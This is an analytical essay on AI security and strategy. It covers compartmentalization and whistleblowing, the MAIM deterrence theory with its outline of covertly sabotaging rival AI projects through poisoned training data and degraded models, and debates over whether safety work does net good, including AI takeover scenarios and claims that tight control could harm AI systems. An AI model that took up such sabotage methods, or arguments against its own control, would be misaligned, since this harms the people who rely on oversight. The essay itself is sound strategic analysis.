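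The two become much harder to separate at levels 4 and 5. RAND's main principle for protecting insights is compartmentalization, where each employee sees only part of the work. Suppose 200 employees know enough to recognise a serious safety problem, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it outside the usual channels. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87%, but it falls to about 18% if only 20 employees know enough. Limits on travel and communication would further discourage employees from reporting.

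Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company promises to share the full risk report with at least 200 employees, to protect staff who report violations, and not to use contracts that stop former employees from raising safety concerns. A company moving towards level 5 would have to make a deliberate effort to keep such rules, because its security staff would have good reasons to give fewer people access to information.

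Safety researchers would lose some freedom as well. If new controls slow all research inside the company equally, about as much safety work would still get done before each new generation of models. The controls are more likely to hurt outside researchers. Many interpretability methods need access to a model's activations, and a small university group may not have the money or clearances to work in an isolated facility. The company could run experiments for the group, but it would then decide which ones to run.

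### Deterrence by sabotage

Another objection is that countries may need to be able to break into one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it produce AI strong enough to dominate the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

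In the scenario Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a country would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then get insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a model as it trains. If that failed, it might openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually use missiles. Since every power knows the others can do this, none should try for an AI monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly the situation, and that it could delay superintelligence and prevent some accidents.

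They therefore warn against making data centres invulnerable, and suggest formal understandings not to fortify AI projects. They compare these to the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, which was made because a country that felt safe from retaliation might have been more willing to attack. Burying a data centre would in any case take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

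But they also want companies to protect weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. These aims are compatible only up to a point. Level 4 might satisfy both, since it should stop criminals and routine spying but not a superpower's top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines Level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat exactly those operations, so it would undermine the deterrent if it worked.

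Such strong protection might prevent some attacks but make others more violent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival expects to lose 100 if a project gives its owner a monopoly. The rival would lose 5 by launching a cyberattack and 40 by launching a missile strike, including the danger of war, and either would stop the project. It will use a cyberattack if it thinks the chance of a monopoly is above 5%. If strong security makes cyberattacks impossible, the rival will leave the project alone until its estimate reaches 40%, and then launch missiles.

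Secrecy is more clearly harmful when it stops rivals from seeing what a data centre is used for. A rival that can see that it mostly serves customers might put the chance of a threat at 2% and do nothing, but one that sees only a guarded building might guess 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections in which an AI system examines the code on site and reports only whether the project follows the agreed limits. That would reassure rivals without giving them the weights, but somebody would have to build an inspector that both sides trusted.

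The theory is open to serious doubt. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, so each side can wait, but under MAIM they threaten to attack a project that hasn't hurt anyone yet, and the attacker does best by striking early. AI development also has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to do AI research, and a breakthrough in methods may not be visible from outside at all.

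Covert sabotage fits the theory especially badly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that look like ordinary training failures, but also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A company that blames bad luck for a failed training run will try again. Tampering could also make an accident more likely, since a model with corrupted data or weights might become dangerous instead of useless.

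Sabotage may also come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues think that automated research could compress ten years of progress into one. At that pace, a rival that takes six months to discover the project and prepare an attack would be five years behind. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that countries will spy on and sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone endorses the theory, and that clear rules would at least make this less dangerous. That is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does little to justify leaving weights easy to steal, because a security flaw that lets a rival state disable a model may also let it take the model and continue the race.

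### How the scenario changes the answer

On a short timeline, the best security will probably arrive too late. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for protection against state attackers by 2028 or 2029 and focuses on the buildings, hardware and staffing that companies must plan years ahead. The Institute for Progress proposes a national sprint to reach SL5 in an essay for its collection *The Launch Sequence*. If AI automates its own development in 2027, companies will have to rely on quicker measures, such as cutting the number of people who can access the model weights.

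A longer timeline gives companies more time to build proper defences, but it also gives rivals more time to catch up without stealing anything. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports researchers' view that China's openly available models are closing the gap with American ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to nonproliferation therefore applies here, since guarding a private model keeps its abilities from criminals only until an open model matches it. Shutting other countries out may also encourage them to build their own systems. After the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, Britain developed its own bomb and tested it six years later.

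The table compares the likely effects of the two kinds of protection as competition and the leader's character vary. "Secrecy" here means hiding capabilities, incidents and internal progress from the public.

| Situation | Protecting weights from theft | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Careful leader, long lead | Strongly positive, because the leader can use the time for safety | Negative, because rivals may assume the worst and outsiders can't check the safety work |
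| Careful leader, close race | Positive if cheap or required of everyone, but costly controls could lose the lead | Mixed, since it may keep rivals from cutting corners but makes agreements harder |
| Careless leader, long lead | Positive against theft and accidents, possibly negative if the leader also wants power | Strongly negative, because nobody else can see the danger |
| Careless leader, close race | Positive, since a theft would add another careless competitor | Negative, because regulators and rivals can't tell when to slow down |

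Protection from theft is positive in most of these cases, except when a leader abuses power or a superpower feels cornered. Controls on the company's executives would reduce the first danger, and inspections would reduce the second. Both require the company to give outsiders access, which it is most likely to resist when it is far ahead.

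## How sure anyone can be of an intervention's sign

Someone who has weighed every known side effect of an intervention can still get its sign wrong, because effects nobody has thought of may be larger. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks this is a problem for nearly all work on AI.

### Karnofsky's estimates

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview published that October, Rob Wiblin asked whether people could now be reasonably confident that a well-defined safety project does good. He suggested that such a project might be 60% likely to be positive and 40% likely to be neutral or harmful, or that the split might be closer to 51/49. Karnofsky tends to think it is closer still, and put it at "50+ε%", where ε is a very small amount. He expects people to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and thinks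 the figure moves towards 50% as they learn of more considerations.

His example was research on detecting whether an AI system is scheming against people. It might work, but it might also draw people away from a better method or convince them that they have solved the problem when they haven't. He agreed with Wiblin that a group could also use such research to control an AI system more reliably and seize power with it.

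The figure near 50% applies to people who want to improve humanity's future over billions of years. Wiblin thought 60/40 was about right for interpretability, alignment and security work if people judged it by how things looked in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky broadly agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable when the aim is smaller, but said most people who go into AI want a larger effect. He thinks handing out malaria bed nets would also be close to 50/50 if one counted the effects on all future generations.

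*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post co-written by Luc Brinkman, paraphrases Karnofsky as thinking there is a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. The post's footnote shows that he didn't say this. He was describing AI work in general, and the 40% in Wiblin's question included projects that make no difference, which Wiblin considered by far the most likely result. If 90% of projects change nothing, 6% help and 4% do harm, then 40% of the projects that have any effect do harm, but the chance that a given project does harm is only 4%.

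The estimate doesn't apply to the whole field either. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all safety work would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the chance would probably be higher, because the errors in different projects partly cancel out.

### The chance of doing good and the average effect

A project can be worth doing even if its chance of doing good is barely above half. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project's known effects add up to +1 and its unknown effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The standard deviation measures how widely the unknown effects vary.

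| Standard deviation of unknown effects | Chance that the total is positive | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | +1 |
| 4 | 60% | +1 |
| 40 | 51% | +1 |

The average stays at +1 because good and bad surprises balance. So Karnofsky can doubt the sign of most work on AI and still consider AI probably the most important problem to work on. But he thinks the doubt offsets part of AI's advantage, so he doesn't rank it many times higher than other causes.

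The example also shows why the whole field could be more likely to have a positive effect than one project. With a standard deviation of 40, a set of 1,600 projects would have an 84% chance of a positive total if their surprises were independent. They probably aren't, since one surprise can affect many projects. If faster AI progress is worse than people think, for example, that counts against every project that causes capabilities spillover. With a correlation of only 0.01 between projects, no number of them would raise the chance above 60%.

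An intervention that seems likely to help can also have a negative average effect if the less likely harm is large enough, as in the earlier example of faster AI progress.

### Whether unknown effects balance out

The results in the table depend on centring the unknown effects on zero. In the last row, moving the centre from 0 to −2 shifts it by one-twentieth of a standard deviation, which nobody could detect. This would lower the chance of a positive total only from 51% to 49%, but it would change the average from +1 to −1.

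DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that nobody has good grounds for putting the centre at zero or any other exact point. Someone who prefers a safety project to doing nothing, out of concern for everyone it could ever affect, has to expect its total consequences to be better. But people can picture those consequences only in crude categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and haven't thought of some of them at all. The same project looks good or bad depending on how they fill in the details, and any choice between the versions is arbitrary. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody can say whether the project is better than, worse than or as good as doing nothing. This doesn't imply that safety work does harm, and it leaves people free to act for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

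William MacAskill thinks that at least some unknown effects balance out. Almost any action changes who is born over the coming millennia, which could do great harm, but he argues that it could equally do more good than anyone expected, so people can judge the action by the effects they can estimate. This works well for changes in who is born, because nobody has a reason to think that an interpretability grant would make those changes bad rather than good, but less well for effects such as acceleration or power concentration, whose causes push in one direction even if people don't yet know which.

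DiGiovanni also argues that discovering a new side effect should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, so they can't keep assuming that those balance exactly. People may also notice some kinds of effect sooner than others. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that people who know how their estimates are biased can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and nobody knows how to combine it.

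The argument is weaker when an intervention is judged against a narrow goal. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement where they understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. A rule that two people must approve access to model weights probably meets both conditions if the aim is to prevent theft next year, but it meets neither if the aim is to improve the far future. Preventing an AI catastrophe within ten years is somewhere in between, since people understand some of the mechanisms but have never faced the situation.

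Critics have struggled to persuade people who take the argument seriously that it is wrong. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe a competition that drew 76 essays in August 2026. The judges reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. But DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and another, Jesse Clifton, had stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons, according to *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a neutral panel would think.

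In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley argued that people can at least rule out some options, and can choose one that is best under some reasonable set of probabilities. Clifton thought this was too weak to outweigh other moral views. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one reasonable set of probabilities but terrible under another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

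### Whether past surprises predict more

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people also make everyday decisions without precise models and without thinking of every possibility, yet nobody concludes that they have no idea what to do. DiGiovanni replied that people understand the far future much less well than everyday matters and have a worse record there of finding considerations that reverse their conclusions.

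Ngo then asked whether a theory of politics and society as good as 20th-century economics would be enough to judge projects such as founding an AI safety movement. DiGiovanni thought not, because a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is too unlike the cases such a theory would cover. In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), an online question-and-answer session, Ben West suggested that Ngo saw the problem as the lack of a theory that people could still develop. DiGiovanni mostly agreed, but thought the theory would have to be extraordinarily good and doubted that skill at forecasting the next few years would carry over.

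Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the alignment community often adopts strategies that backfire. But someone can accept that and still think people could learn to choose better strategies.

West questioned whether the record contains many real surprises. One of DiGiovanni's examples is the early campaign to warn people about advanced AI, which presumably seemed clearly good at the time. West pointed out that Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" by 2011, and that by 2015 someone had told West that MIRI, an early AI safety institute, was doing net harm for this reason. On West's account, people misjudged a risk they knew about. DiGiovanni answered that people knew of the risk only vaguely and gave it too little weight because they hadn't pictured how it would happen.

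Analysts can reduce misjudgements of known risks by estimating them more carefully, as the break-even calculations for spillover try to do, but this doesn't help with a risk that nobody has identified. The evidence on AI safety favours West so far. DiGiovanni writes in *Quotes* that nearly all the side effects collected there, including Wei Dai's point about visible problems, were already known. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* likewise says that people had raised every item on it several years earlier, though the list seems unlikely to be complete. It very tentatively puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at maybe 60%.

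The historical record looks worse over a longer period. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have spread Christianity by force and never considered promoting science. Another participant in the session mentioned the alchemists who developed gunpowder while looking for eternal life. West doubted that such effects last as strongly as people imagine, but agreed that a lack of recent surprises doesn't rule out future ones.

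Past surprises are also stronger evidence that more surprises will come than that those surprises will be bad. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfire because their effects are inherently hard to predict. Unpredictability by itself makes both good and bad surprises larger. It lowers the average outcome only if the bad surprises tend to outweigh the good ones.

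People choose projects whose known effects look good, so new discoveries will probably lower their estimates of those projects' value more often than raise them. That is a reason to reduce an estimate from +1 to perhaps +0.3, but it would make the estimate negative only if similar projects had usually done harm.

### Projects that change nothing

Paul Christiano accepts that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions eventually make the world worse through unforeseeable chains of events. But he objects to giving large weight to foreseeable harms. He thinks quantitative estimates usually don't justify that weight, because changing the world a lot takes a lot of effort and people rarely do it by accident. He thinks the more important danger for someone seriously trying to do good is that their work won't matter.

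Christiano has listed ways that even his own research could do harm, such as by crowding out better researchers or making irresponsible projects look respectable. It could also spread mistakes. If he is 80% sure of a view and persuades others of it, there is a 20% chance that he has misled them.

One reply to Christiano is that people who are right about AI when most researchers are wrong may influence its development far out of proportion to their numbers. He also accepts that the estimates differ for people who seek political power or try to undermine other people's plans. His reassurance therefore applies better to an ordinary interpretability project than to a campaign to give a government agency new powers.

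Others argue that some forethought is better than none. Suppose two equally skilled teams have an hour with the rules of a new board game, and one studies them while the other watches television. The first team is the better bet, even though it gets no feedback and may come up with some bad strategies. Similarly, it seems better for a researcher to work out what would happen if a programmer accidentally reversed an AI system's goal than for nobody to think about it.

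This argument is strongest for research with a specific benefit and no equally specific harm. It is weaker when people with other aims could use what the researcher publishes. A board game also has written rules and an agreed way to win. People in this debate mostly accept that both kinds of research exist, but disagree about how much safety work falls into each.

A cautious funder might instead save money until the effects of safety work become clearer. DiGiovanni mentions this option, but doubts that leaving decisions to the future avoids the problem. A funder could learn a great deal by waiting if powerful AI is twenty years away, but if it is a year away, most of the chances to use the money may be gone before anyone knows more.

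### When the sign depends on values

Two people could agree about everything an intervention would cause and still disagree about its sign. Much safety work makes it more likely that people rather than AI systems will control the future. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky wasn't sure this is better. He thought AI systems might be kinder than people, and that a person who took over the world might be more likely than an AI to cause suffering on purpose. But he also thought that minds more sophisticated than ours might be worse by human values, and that those may be the only values people have to judge by.

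*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes the related worry that safety measures may replace a takeover by AI with a takeover by people. Suppose an AI takeover has a value of 0 and a future without any takeover has a value of 1. If half of the AI takeovers that a measure prevents become human takeovers instead, the measure is net negative only if a human takeover is worth less than −1. That threshold is −4 if a fifth become human takeovers, and about −0.11 if nine in ten do. The sign of measures that also restrain the people in charge, such as internal controls on a company's chief executive, depends less on the value assigned to a human takeover.

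The sign can also depend on whether AI systems can be harmed. If they can, preventing human extinction may matter less than it seems, because other beings whose lives matter could survive. Measures that restrict AI systems could also hurt them, or make them hostile to the people who control them. Suppose a measure is worth 100 units to people but would do 1,000 units of harm to AI systems if they can suffer. Its expected value is negative for anyone who thinks the chance that they can suffer is above 10%, but positive for anyone who gives their suffering no weight. This objection applies less to interpretability research than to tight control, since the research might help people find out whether a system suffers.

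Charbel Raphael argues that people who are unsure about such questions still have a reason to prevent extinction, because humanity can correct its mistakes only if it survives. The argument holds only if survivors remain free to change course, which a dictator with obedient AI systems might prevent. AI systems that replaced humanity might also be able to correct mistakes, which would weaken the argument.
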